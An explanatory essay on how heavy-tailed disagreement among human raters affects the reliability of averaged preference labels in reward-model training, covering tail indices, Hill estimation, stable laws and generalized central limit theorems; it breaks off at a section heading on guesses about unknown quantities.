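# Heavy-tailed rater disagreement and the reliability of averaged preference labels for training reward models

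## What is a tail index, and where are human judgements averaged in reward-model training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when nobody can specify a good answer in advance but most people can recognize one. Those people are called raters here, and are also known as annotators or labelers. Raters often disagree considerably, so developers usually collect many judgements and average them. How well averaging works depends partly on how extreme occasional judgements can be, which statisticians summarize with a number called the tail index.

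### From a judgement to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. First, developers take a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements of its responses and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer, and it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model until its responses get high scores from the reward model, which takes the place of the human raters in this step.

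Small errors in the scores can grow at that point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the goal as high expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the score and $\beta$ a setting for how hard training pushes. If the score of one response is too high by $\delta$, its odds against every other response go up by a factor of $e^{\beta\delta}$. With $\beta = 5$ and an error of half a point, that is a factor of about 12.

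Outsiders know little about how companies collect these judgements. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and many teams now use feedback from AI models instead. So most of the evidence outsiders can check about real raters comes from a few public datasets.

### What a rater records

The most common label is a binary choice, in which the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many interfaces use a finer scale, such as five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers often discard the extra detail and train only on which response the rater preferred.

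A graded rating puts a single response on a short scale, such as 0 to 4 or 1 to 5.

Raters are much less often asked for an amount on an open scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The raters didn't actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a response rated 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

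All of these labels reflect a preference strength, which is how much better the rater finds one response than the other. A binary choice records only which response the rater prefers, while an amount can in principle record the full strength, including the occasional enormous value.

### Where the averaging happens

Some of this averaging is explicit. Several raters score the same response, and the dataset's builders replace their scores with the mean because a single rater is unreliable. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single rater at 0.62, where 1 is perfect, for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia. The equivalent of the mean for binary choices is a majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice.

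The rest of the averaging is implicit, and it happens even if nobody ever computes a mean. Training a reward model means choosing scores that minimize a loss, a measure of misfit added up over all the labels. For ratings the usual loss is the squared error. If $n$ raters give one response the ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$, with mean $\bar y$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r-y_i)^2 = n(r-\bar y)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2 .$$

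The last sum doesn't contain $r$, so the best score is $r = \bar y$. Ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 1 give a score of 2.75 whether the developer averages them beforehand or feeds them in one at a time. Whitfill and Slocum use the same loss for dollar amounts, with the difference between two scores in place of $r$. The lack of an upper limit on these amounts matters a lot, because one large amount can pull the mean far from the others. For example, amounts of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 dollars have a mean of 21.6, which isn't close to any of them.

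Binary choices need a rule that connects scores to choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard one, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} .$$

The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, is the link function here: it turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually chose:

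$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) .$$

With a lead of 2, this costs 0.13 if the rater agrees and 2.13 if the rater doesn't.

Suppose several raters compare the same pair, and a share $p$ of them choose A. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = p$, so the fitted probability that A wins is the average of the raters' votes, with a vote for A counted as 1 and a vote for B as 0. If three raters in four choose A, the loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log 3$, or about 1.1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes the training as adjusting predicted win probabilities until they match the observed win rates.

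Taking a majority vote before training changes the result. If three of four raters prefer A, the pair is labelled as a win for A, and the reward lead that best fits that pair alone is infinite. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and on every rater's label, using MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. On pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every rater's label.

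Whitfill and Slocum point out that most preference datasets have only one comparison for each pair, so the averaging may happen across pairs rather than within them. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each response, the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks responses by their average win rate against the other candidates. A real reward model can't set each score independently because it shares parameters across prompts, so one rater's label also shifts the scores of responses that the rater never saw.

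Both losses are in use, and neither is clearly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that reward models trained on ratings and those trained on comparisons performed about equally well, and that combining the two kinds of training can improve results. A model trained on ratings first and comparisons second scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 93.0 for ratings alone.

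### The tail index

A quantity $X$ has a power-law tail with tail index $a$ if, for large $x$,

$$P(X > x) = L(x)\,x^{-a},$$

where $L$ varies so slowly that $L(kx)/L(x)$ tends to 1 for every fixed $k > 0$. This is the definition in Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, and in practice one can think of $L$ as a constant. Each doubling of $x$ then divides the chance of exceeding it by $2^a$, however far out one already is. With $a = 1.5$ the divisor is 2.8. For a normal distribution the divisor itself keeps growing, so really distant values practically never occur.

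The index settles which moments exist, a moment being the average of a power of $X$. The Pareto distribution makes this easy to check, since its tail is exactly $x^{-a}$ from $x = 1$ upwards:

$$E[X^m] = \int_1^\infty x^m\, a x^{-a-1}\,dx = \frac{a}{a-m} \quad \text{if } m < a,$$

and infinite otherwise. So the mean is finite only when $a$ is above 1, and the variance only when $a$ is above 2. A Pareto with index 1.5 has a mean of exactly 3 and no finite variance: draws up to size $T$ contribute $3(\sqrt{T}-1)$ to the mean square, which is 27 for $T = 100$ and 297 for $T = 10{,}000$, and it never levels off.

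Some distributions have no standard deviation, so the table below compares distributions using half the distance between the quartiles as the typical spread, and measures outward from the median. The Cauchy distribution in the table is a symmetric, bell-shaped curve with tail index 1.

| Distribution | Tail index | Mean | Variance | Chance of a draw beyond 10 spreads | Beyond 100 spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
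| Normal | none (falls faster than any power) | finite | finite | about 1 in 65 billion | below $10^{-900}$ |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 1.5 | finite | infinite | 4.3% | 0.18% |
| Cauchy | 1 | does not exist | infinite | 6.3% | 0.64% |

If judgements followed the Pareto distribution, about one in five panels of five independent raters would contain a judgement more than ten spreads out. The share would be more than one in four under the Cauchy distribution and practically zero under the normal.

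A small sample may not show any of this. As *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains, any finite set of numbers has a finite average even when the true mean is infinite, and the problem appears only when we draw repeated samples and some give a huge average. The same is true of the variance. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation to put everyone on one scale. We can always compute a standard deviation from the sample, but if the tail index is below 2, there is no finite true value for it to converge to.

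Definitions of "heavy-tailed" and conventions for reporting the tail index vary. Here "heavy-tailed" means having a power-law tail, whatever the index. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) reserves the term for an index below 2, while many probability texts apply it to any tail heavier than an exponential, including that of the lognormal, whose moments are all finite. Some authors quote the exponent of the density, $a + 1$, so their threshold for infinite variance is 3 rather than 2. Extreme-value statisticians use $\xi = 1/a$, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

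### Estimating it from data

The standard tool is the Hill estimator. Sort the $n$ observations from smallest, $X_{(1)}$, to largest, $X_{(n)}$, and pick a number $k$ of top values to use. Then

$$\frac{1}{\hat a} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\log X_{(n-i+1)} - \log X_{(n-k)}\right].$$

It works because a Pareto variable's log distance above the cut-off is exponentially distributed with mean $1/a$, so the average of these distances estimates $1/a$.

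Suppose the six largest amounts in an invented dataset are 40, 20, 18, 15, 12 and 10 dollars. With $k = 5$, the cut-off is 10, the ratios to it are 4, 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, and their logarithms average 0.651. The estimated index is 1.54, which implies infinite variance. With $k = 2$, the cut-off is 18, the logarithms average 0.452, and the estimated index is 2.21, which implies finite variance.

So the answer can depend on the choice of cut-off. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) explains that the estimate is erratic when $k$ is too small and biased when $k$ is too large, because a large $k$ lets in observations that don't belong to the tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold. They also note that the Hill estimator depends on where zero lies. Adding ten dollars to every amount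 above raises the estimate for $k = 5$ from 1.54 to 2.53.

Sample size is a worse problem for rating data. The relative standard error of the estimated index is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of tail observations, so telling an index of 1.5 from one of 2 at two standard errors takes about 36 tail observations. If only the top tenth of judgements follows the power law, about 360 judgements are needed. HelpSteer2 has three to five raters per response, which is too few to estimate the tail index of rater disagreement for a single response. An analyst has to pool deviations across many responses, and if some responses are more divisive than others, the pooled deviations can look heavier-tailed than the judgements of any one response.

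Even a large sample can give a tail-index estimate that is too high, which makes the tails look lighter than they are. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated 10,000 draws from stable laws, the family of distributions that keep their shape when independent copies are added, and found that an estimate near 3 is quite compatible with a true index of about 1.8.

The method doesn't work on graded ratings. If the top labels on a 1-to-5 scale are all 5s and the cut-off falls on a 4, every log ratio is $\log(5/4)$ and the estimate is 4.5, whatever the raters felt. If the same scale is numbered 0 to 4, the estimate becomes 3.5. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) recommends a separate estimator for discrete data, but warns that a power law can appear to fit data that come from a different distribution. Hanel, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2016), in *Fitting Power-laws in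 empirical data with estimators that work for all exponents*, show that one can fit any exponent on a bounded range. A fitted exponent below 2 on a five-point scale is therefore not evidence of infinite variance.

### What a reliable average needs

Each rater's judgement of a response can be written as $y_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is the mean over all the raters one might have asked and $e_i$ is the rater's deviation from it. People who average labels usually rely on the square-root rule, under which the standard error of the mean of $n$ judgements is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $e_i$. Averaging four judgements therefore gives half the standard error of a single one. The rule holds and is useful only if three conditions are met.

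The rule contains $s$, so it needs tails light enough for the variance to be finite, which an index above 2 guarantees. Between 1 and 2, the mean still exists and the average still approaches it, but more slowly. At 1, the Cauchy case, the mean doesn't exist. The recorded labels, the preference strengths behind them and the trained reward model's scores are different quantities, so a tail index for one doesn't apply to the others.

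The raters must be independent enough for averaging to cancel their errors. If they all favour longer answers, for example, that bias remains in the average, no matter how many raters there are or how thin the tails of their judgements are.

The mean must also be the quantity the developer wants. If half the raters love a response and half hate it, a large sample will estimate $m$ precisely, but $m$ won't match any rater's opinion. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements in two datasets to differences of taste or underspecified prompts, and only a minority to outright errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons produces a score that depends on the pooling rule, not a neutral human preference. Whitfill and Slocum instead treat the developer's own preference as the target, so there is no conflict between people to settle. On that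 view, disagreement among raters is measurement error, and the mean is a sensible quantity to estimate, provided it exists.

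## What happens to an average when the tail index is below two?

The square-root rule comes from the central limit theorem, which needs a finite variance. If the variance is infinite, a more general theorem applies, and the errors of the average are mostly modest but occasionally enormous. Everything below assumes independent raters whose judgements all come from one distribution.

### The ordinary central limit theorem

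Let $\bar X_n$ be the average of $n$ judgements with mean $m$ and finite standard deviation $s$. The theorem is that, as $n$ grows,

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\bar X_n - m)}{s} \to N(0,1),$$

where the arrow means that the probability of landing in any given range approaches the normal one. So for large $n$ the average lies within $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$ of $m$ about 95% of the time, whatever the individual judgements look like.

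How large $n$ must be for the average to be close to normal depends on the distribution. Taleb shows that the sum of three draws from a uniform distribution already looks bell-shaped, while sums of 1,000 draws from a Pareto distribution with index 2 are still far from normal. If the third moment is finite, which an index above 3 guarantees, the gap to the normal distribution shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

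*A de Bruijn identity for symmetric stable laws* (2013) notes that if we rescale by $\sqrt{n}$, a finite variance is both necessary and sufficient for a normal limit.

### Stable laws

Only certain distributions can be the limit of rescaled sums. If we split a very long list of judgements in half, the sum of each half has roughly the limiting shape, and so does the total. Adding two independent copies of the limit must therefore give the same shape, up to shift and scale. Stable laws are the distributions with this property. Three of them have simple formulas: the normal, with index 2, the Cauchy, with index 1, and the Lévy distribution, with index 1/2, which takes only positive values.

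The others are easier to describe through the characteristic function $\varphi(t) = E[e^{itX}]$. It is convenient because the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions. For a stable law with index $a \neq 1$,

$$\varphi(t) = \exp\!\left(i\mu t - |\sigma t|^{a}\left[1 - i\beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(t)\tan\tfrac{\pi a}{2}\right]\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the location (the mean, if $a$ is above 1), $\sigma$ is the spread, and $\beta$ is the skewness parameter, which runs from $-1$ to 1. A distribution with $\beta = 0$ is symmetric, and one with $\beta = 1$ has a power-law tail only on the right. At $a = 2$ the tangent is zero, so $\beta$ has no effect and the distribution is normal.

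The sum of $n$ independent copies has characteristic function $\varphi^n$. The location becomes $n\mu$, and $|\sigma t|^a$ becomes $n|\sigma t|^a$, which is the same as replacing $\sigma$ with $n^{1/a}\sigma$. So the spread of the sum grows like $n^{1/a}$, and the spread of the average changes like $n^{1/a-1}$, which is the square-root rule when $a = 2$.

### The generalized central limit theorem

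The judgements themselves don't have to follow a stable law, but their tails have to be regular enough. Suppose that for large $x$

$$P(X > x) \approx c\,x^{-a}, \qquad P(X < -x) \approx d\,x^{-a},$$

with $c$ and $d$ not both zero. If one tail is lighter than the other, its constant is zero. The generalized central limit theorem, of which Paul Lévy published the first complete proof in 1937, is that the sum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a stable law. The index of the limit is $a$ or 2, whichever is smaller. If $a$ is below 2, the skewness parameter is

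$$\beta = \frac{c-d}{c+d}.$$

Amounts that can't be negative have $d = 0$ and therefore $\beta = 1$. The shift and the rescaling depend on the index:

| Tail index $a$ | Subtract from the sum | Divide by a multiple of | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | nothing | $n^{1/a}$ | stable, index $a$ |
| 1 | $(c-d)\,n\log n$ | $n$ | stable, index 1 (Cauchy if $c=d$) |
| between 1 and 2 | $nm$ | $n^{1/a}$ | stable, index $a$ |
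| 2 | $nm$ | $\sqrt{n\log n}$ | normal |
| above 2 | $nm$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | normal |

For any index below 2, the divisor that gives a limit with $\sigma = 1$ is

$$\left[\frac{\pi(c+d)}{2\,\Gamma(a)\sin(\pi a/2)}\right]^{1/a} n^{1/a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Loría and Bhadra (2024), in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*, list the same constants, but their entry for indices between 1 and 2 lacks the factor $\pi^{1/a}$. *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) has it.

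For symmetric judgements centred on zero, the proof takes two lines. If the variance is finite, $\varphi(t)$ is close to $1 - s^2t^2/2$ for small $t$. A power-law tail with index below 2 changes this to $1 - k|t|^a$ for some constant $k$. Then

$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{t}{n^{1/a}}\right)^{n} \approx \left(1 - \frac{k|t|^a}{n}\right)^{n} \to e^{-k|t|^a},$$

which is the characteristic function of a symmetric stable law. Godrèche (2018), in *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum*, gives a similar short proof for positive variables.

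The conditions in *Fluctuations of observables in dynamical systems* (2012) allow the tails to be power laws multiplied by a slowly varying factor, such as a logarithm, provided both tails share it. The divisor may then need its own slowly varying factor, which affects the speed of convergence.

### Why the largest judgement sets the scale

The size of the largest judgement also explains the power $n^{1/a}$. Among $n$ judgements, we expect about $n\,c\,x^{-a}$ to exceed $x$. This number falls to one at $x = (cn)^{1/a}$, so the largest judgement is typically of order $n^{1/a}$. For a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, the largest judgement is about 22 with 100 judgements and 464 with 10,000.

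Now take only the judgements below $T = n^{1/a}$. Their mean square grows like $T^{2-a}$, so the standard deviation of their sum is of order

$$\sqrt{n\,T^{2-a}} = n^{1/a}.$$

When the tail index $a$ is below 2, the sum of $n$ judgements fluctuates by an amount of order $n^{1/a}$, the same order as the largest single judgement. Adding raters doesn't make the most extreme judgement negligible, because a larger panel will usually contain a more extreme one. If the index is above 2, the combined fluctuation of the ordinary judgements is of order $\sqrt{n}$, which grows faster than $n^{1/a}$, so the largest judgement has less influence as the panel grows.

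When the tail index $a$ is between 1 and 2, the total of $n$ judgements is close to $nm$, where $m$ is the mean. The largest judgement is a small part of this total but a large part of its deviation from $nm$. When $a$ is below 1, the largest judgement is a large part of the total itself. For positive judgements and large $n$, the total divided by its largest term averages about $1/(1-a)$, which is 2 when $a$ is 0.5.

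### How many raters it takes to halve the error

If the variance of one judgement is infinite, so is the variance of any average of finitely many. The standard error is therefore useless as a measure of precision. Taleb uses the mean absolute deviation instead, which is finite whenever the index is above 1. For $n$ draws from a stable law, the mean absolute deviation of the sum is exactly $n^{1/a}$ times that of a single draw. Dividing by $n$ gives

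$$\text{typical error of the average} \;\propto\; n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

Cutting the error by a factor of $k$ requires a panel $k^{a/(a-1)}$ times as large. The exponent is 2 when $a = 2$ and grows without limit as $a$ falls to 1.

| Tail index | Error shrinks like | Growth in raters to halve it | Growth to cut it tenfold | 5 raters cut it by | 100 raters cut it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 | 100 | 2.2 | 10 |
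| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 | 1 million | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.1 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 | 100 billion | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | does not shrink | never | never | 1 | 1 |

The first row is for a normal distribution, the stable law with index 2. Averaging helps slightly less for a power law with an index of exactly 2, because its divisor includes a logarithm.

At a tail index of 1.5, the loss of precision is modest for panels as small as those in HelpSteer2. Averaging five raters cuts the error by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.2. The loss is much greater for large panels meant to give a precise average.

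For distributions other than stable laws, these factors hold only in the limit. Taleb tabulates how quickly the mean absolute deviation of a sum actually grows for Pareto distributions and for Student's t, a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails. Converted into the factor by which averaging 100 draws cuts the typical error, the figures are:

| Tail index | Limit theorem | Student's t | Pareto |
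|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 10 (ignoring the logarithm) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

With 100 raters, the boundary at 2 is much less sharp than the theorem suggests. A Pareto distribution with index 3 has a finite variance, and averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation by a factor of exactly ten. But rare extreme draws account for much of that standard deviation, and the typical error falls only by a factor of about seven. An index of 2.2 is therefore still some cause for concern, while an index of 1.8 doesn't make the average useless.

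### Between one and two: consistent but slow

The law of large numbers requires only a finite mean, so when the tail index is between 1 and 2, the average converges to $m$ and is a consistent estimate of it.

If the heavy tail is only on the high side, though, the average is usually too low. By the formula for stable laws with $\beta = 1$, the average of a large panel falls below the true mean with probability $1/a$, which is 67% for an index of 1.5 and 83% for an index of 1.2. This happens because the true mean includes the contribution of enormous judgements that most panels don't contain. When a panel does contain one, its average overshoots, sometimes by a lot. Underestimates stay relatively small. For an index of 1.5, Godrèche's formulas imply that the probability of an underestimate falls off like the exponential of minus the cube of its size, while the probability of an overestimate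 still follows a power law.

The usual error bar is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation. The squared judgements have tail index $a/2$, which is below 1, so the sample variance grows like $n^{2/a-1}$. The error bar therefore shrinks like $n^{1/a-1}$, the same rate as the true error. But the error divided by $s/\sqrt{n}$ no longer approaches a normal distribution. Its limit depends on the tail index and the skewness, so 1.96 is the wrong multiplier for a 95% interval.

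Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, build on the same kind of cancellation. Stochastic gradient descent fits a model in many small steps, each based on a noisy estimate of the slope of the loss. They study the average of the successive parameter values when this noise has a tail index between 1 and 2. The error again shrinks like $n^{-(1-1/a)}$, up to a slowly varying factor, and confidence methods that assume a finite variance fail. Their method divides by a second moment computed from the same run, so that the unknown scale cancels, and uses short extra runs to find the right multiplier. It doesn't need an estimate of the tail index, which is an advantage because the index is hard to estimate. The result shows that the slow rate isn't limited to simple averages, but it doesn't carry over directly to reward-model training. The proof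 assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one with a single, well-curved minimum, and neural reward models don't generally have such a loss.

### At one and below

The Cauchy distribution centred on zero has $\varphi(t) = e^{-\sigma|t|}$. The average of $n$ draws has

$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{t}{n}\right)^{n} = \left(e^{-\sigma|t|/n}\right)^{n} = e^{-\sigma|t|},$$

which is the distribution we started with. The average of a million Cauchy judgements is exactly as variable as a single one. The centre of the distribution still exists, and other estimators, such as the median, can find it.

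If the tails are lopsided and the index is exactly 1, the average also drifts as the number of raters $n$ grows. The theorem requires subtracting $(c-d)\,n\log n$ from the sum, so the average rises by about $(c-d)\log n$. For a Pareto distribution with index 1, each tenfold increase in the number of raters adds about 2.3 to the typical average, in units where the smallest possible judgement is 1.

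When the tail index $a$ is below 1, averaging makes the label less reliable than a single judgement. If the judgements are positive, their average grows without limit as raters are added, like $n^{1/a-1}$. The simplest example is the Lévy distribution, with $a = 1/2$, where the average of $n$ draws has the same distribution as $n$ times a single draw. A hundred raters would then typically produce an average a hundred times as large as a typical single judgement. With symmetric tails, the average doesn't grow in one particular direction, but its spread increases at the same rate, so picking one rater at random would be better.

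### The chance of a large error

The convergence rate describes the typical error. The chance of a large error follows a different rule, and it differs much more between heavy and light tails.

For the average to be too high by $t$, the sum has to be too high by $nt$. Under a power law, the most likely way for this to happen is for one rater to supply the whole excess, and any of the $n$ raters could be the one. Hence, for large $n$ and any index above 1,

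$$P(\bar X_n - m > t) \;\approx\; n\,P(X - m > nt) \;\approx\; c\,n^{1-a}\,t^{-a}.$$

Godrèche derives the corresponding formula for the density of the sum. With light tails, one rater almost never supplies an excess of that size. Many raters have to be somewhat too high at once, and the probability falls exponentially with $n$. For exponentially distributed judgements, the chance that the average exceeds $r$ times the mean (with $r$ above 1) falls roughly like

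$$e^{-n(r-1-\log r)}.$$

The table compares a Pareto distribution (index 1.5) with an exponential distribution, both with mean 3. The Pareto figure for five raters is rough because the approximation is meant for larger panels.

| Raters | Chance that the average is more than double the mean, Pareto | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | roughly 6% | 3% |
| 100 | 2% | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | practically zero |

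With five raters, the two distributions carry similar risks. With 100, the exponential risk is practically zero, but the Pareto risk is still about a third of its five-rater level. A developer who averages 100 Pareto-distributed judgements for each of 10,000 responses should expect around 200 responses whose averages are more than double the true mean.

Godrèche illustrates this with sums of 500 draws from the same Pareto distribution. The expected total is 1,500, and a plot shows six cases where it came to 6,000. In five of them, a single draw accounts for nearly all of the excess of 4,500. In the sixth, the excess is split between two large draws. Such split cases become rarer as $n$ grows, by a factor of order $n^{-(a-1)}$. If the draws were exponential, the excess would be spread evenly over all 500. A practical check when an average looks far too high is therefore to look at the largest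 judgement in the panel, which probably explains it.

The single-rater formula also holds for indices above 2. The central part of the average's distribution is then normal, but the far tail is still a power law. According to Godrèche, the changeover comes at roughly $\sqrt{(a-2)\log n}$ standard errors from the mean. For an index of 3, that is about 2.1 standard errors with 100 raters and 3.0 with 10,000. These are rough, leading-order estimates, but they suggest that five-sigma errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, even when the variance is finite.

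### The boundary at two

When the tail index is exactly 2, the variance is infinite, but it grows only logarithmically as we include larger judgements. The centred sum of the judgements still has a normal limit if we divide it by $\sqrt{n\log n}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. The typical error of the average is of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so halving it takes more than four times as many raters, or about 5.5 times as many when starting from 100.

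The size of the error is therefore close to the ordinary case, but its distribution converges to normal extremely slowly. Börgers and Greengard (2018), in *Slow Convergence in Generalized Central Limit Theorems*, proved that convergence is at best logarithmic whenever the divisor has the form $n^{1/a}L(n)$, where $L$ varies slowly but tends to zero or infinity. This includes the boundary case, where $L(n) = \sqrt{\log n}$. Their result covers every index up to 2, provided the limit is symmetric.

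The proof compares a panel of $n$ with a panel of $2n$. The sum of the larger panel is the sum of two independent panels of $n$. Suppose each of these, divided by $n^{1/a}L(n)$, is close to the stable law. By stability, their combined sum is then close to the same law when divided by $(2n)^{1/a}L(n)$. But the theorem prescribes $(2n)^{1/a}L(2n)$ for a panel of that size. The two divisors differ by the factor $L(n)/L(2n)$, so at least one of the approximations must be off by an amount proportional to

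$$\left|1 - \frac{L(n)}{L(2n)}\right|.$$

At the boundary, this is 0.068 for $n = 100$ and still 0.024 for $n = 10^6$. It is roughly $\log 2/(2\log n)$, so to halve it we have to square the number of judgements, from 100 to 10,000 and then to 100 million.

An "at best logarithmic" rate is slow, but the error at a given panel size may still be small. For $n = 100$, their inequality guarantees only that some probability is off by at least about half a percentage point, for a panel of either 100 or 200. The actual error can be larger. For a symmetric density that falls off exactly like $|x|^{-3}$, the error is of order $\log\log n/\log n$, which drops by less than half between 100 judgements and a million. A more careful choice of divisor improves this to $1/\log n$, which is still very slow.

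This result does not apply to exact power laws with an index below 2, because their divisor is $n^{1/a}$ with no extra factor. They can still converge slowly to the stable law, as Godrèche's plots of the exact distribution of sums of 125, 250 and 500 draws show for one distribution with index 1.5. Nobody can tell from a few hundred judgements whether $L$ is constant, but error bars that rely on the limiting distribution deserve some scepticism in either case.

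### What "unreliable" means in each regime

Suppose a developer asks a second, independent panel of the same size to judge the same response, and compares the two averages.

If the tail index is well above 2, averages from different panels differ by about as much as the usual error bars predict. These differences shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the panel size, so an average is unreliable only when the panel is too small.

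When the tail index is between 1 and 2, averages from larger panels still converge, but more slowly. Agreement between panels is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. With a one-sided tail and an index of 1.2, two large panels both fall below the true mean about 69% of the time, and they can agree reasonably well when they do. The usual error bars are wrong too, and a single rater occasionally throws an average far off. The mean is still a sensible target, but estimating it accurately takes many raters.

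If judgements follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1, the averages of two 1,000-rater panels differ exactly as much as the judgements of two individual raters. The distribution has no mean for the average to estimate. When the tail index is below 1, disagreement between panels grows with their size, and if all judgements are positive, the average depends mainly on how many people the developer asked.

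These results assume that the power law continues forever. It can't on a bounded rating scale, so the ordinary central limit theorem describes the average well once it includes enough ratings.

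## Are human judgements ever that heavy-tailed?

Only answers without an upper limit can have a tail index below two, so the evidence must come from studies that let people write down any number. Researchers have collected such answers about unknown quantities, damages in lawsuits and, recently, the value of chatbot responses. Guesses about unknown quantities seem to have a tail index below two, at least over the observable range. Damages vary enormously from person to person, largely because people lack a common unit. The limited evidence on chatbot responses suggests a finite variance.

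### Guesses about unknown quantities

Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, asked people in France 29 questions about quantities that few of them knew, many of them very large. They collected 5,394 estimates that people made before seeing anyone else's, or 186 per question. To put the questions on one scale, they divided each estimate $E$ by the true answer $T$ and took the base-ten logarithm:

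$$X = \log_{10}(E/T).$$

An estimate 100 times too high has $X = 2$, and one 100 times too low has $X = -2$. With all the questions combined, a Cauchy distribution fitted $X$ much better than a normal one, because a fair number of estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. A parallel experiment in Japan produced an almost identical distribution on the questions asked in both countries.

A Cauchy distribution for the logarithm is far more extreme than one for the estimates themselves. Let $\sigma$ be the width of the distribution, measured as half the distance between its quartiles. The chance that an estimate exceeds the median estimate by a factor of $k$ or more is then, for large $k$, about

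$$\frac{\sigma}{\pi \log_{10} k}.$$

To halve this chance, we have to square $k$, whereas under a power law we only have to multiply $k$ by a constant. The tail is therefore heavier than any power law, which means the tail index is zero and the mean of the estimates is infinite.

This can't be literally true. If the logarithms of people's estimates followed a Cauchy distribution with a width of one order of magnitude, about one person in 300 would exceed the median by a factor of $10^{100}$ or more. Nobody guesses like that, and the experiment only allowed answers within three, five or seven orders of magnitude of the truth, depending on the question. In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020) suspected that these limits had made the Cauchy distribution fit better than it should. People with a more extreme answer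 in mind had to choose one inside the limits, which probably inflated the number of estimates between five and seven orders of magnitude from the truth.

### Should uninformed guesses be Cauchy?

The 2017 study also gave a theoretical reason to expect this shape. It argued that if nobody has any idea of the answer, the average of their answers can't be a better or worse estimate than a single answer, so the average must have the same distribution as a single answer. The Cauchy distribution has this property, so uninformed estimates should follow it. Where people do know something, averaging should help, and their estimates should look more like a normal distribution.

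The trouble is in the first step. Suppose people who know nothing about a quantity each roll a die and report the result, and let the true answer be $\theta$. The expected squared error of one report is $(\theta - 3.5)^2 + \tfrac{35}{12}$, and that of the average of $n$ reports is

$$(\theta-3.5)^2 + \frac{35}{12\,n}.$$

So the average is better by this measure whatever $\theta$ is, even though the rolls contain no information about $\theta$. With more rolls, the average approaches 3.5, which may be far from $\theta$. Averaging makes an estimate more repeatable whenever the variance is finite, whether or not the individual judgements contain any information.

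The argument also gives no reason to choose one scale over another. If ignorance made the logarithms Cauchy, it should make the estimates themselves Cauchy too. But an estimate of the number of stars in the Milky Way can't follow a Cauchy distribution, which includes negative values. Jayles and colleagues worked with logarithms because people tend to think about large numbers in orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable premise, but it comes from psychology, not from the argument about ignorance.

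### One question at a time

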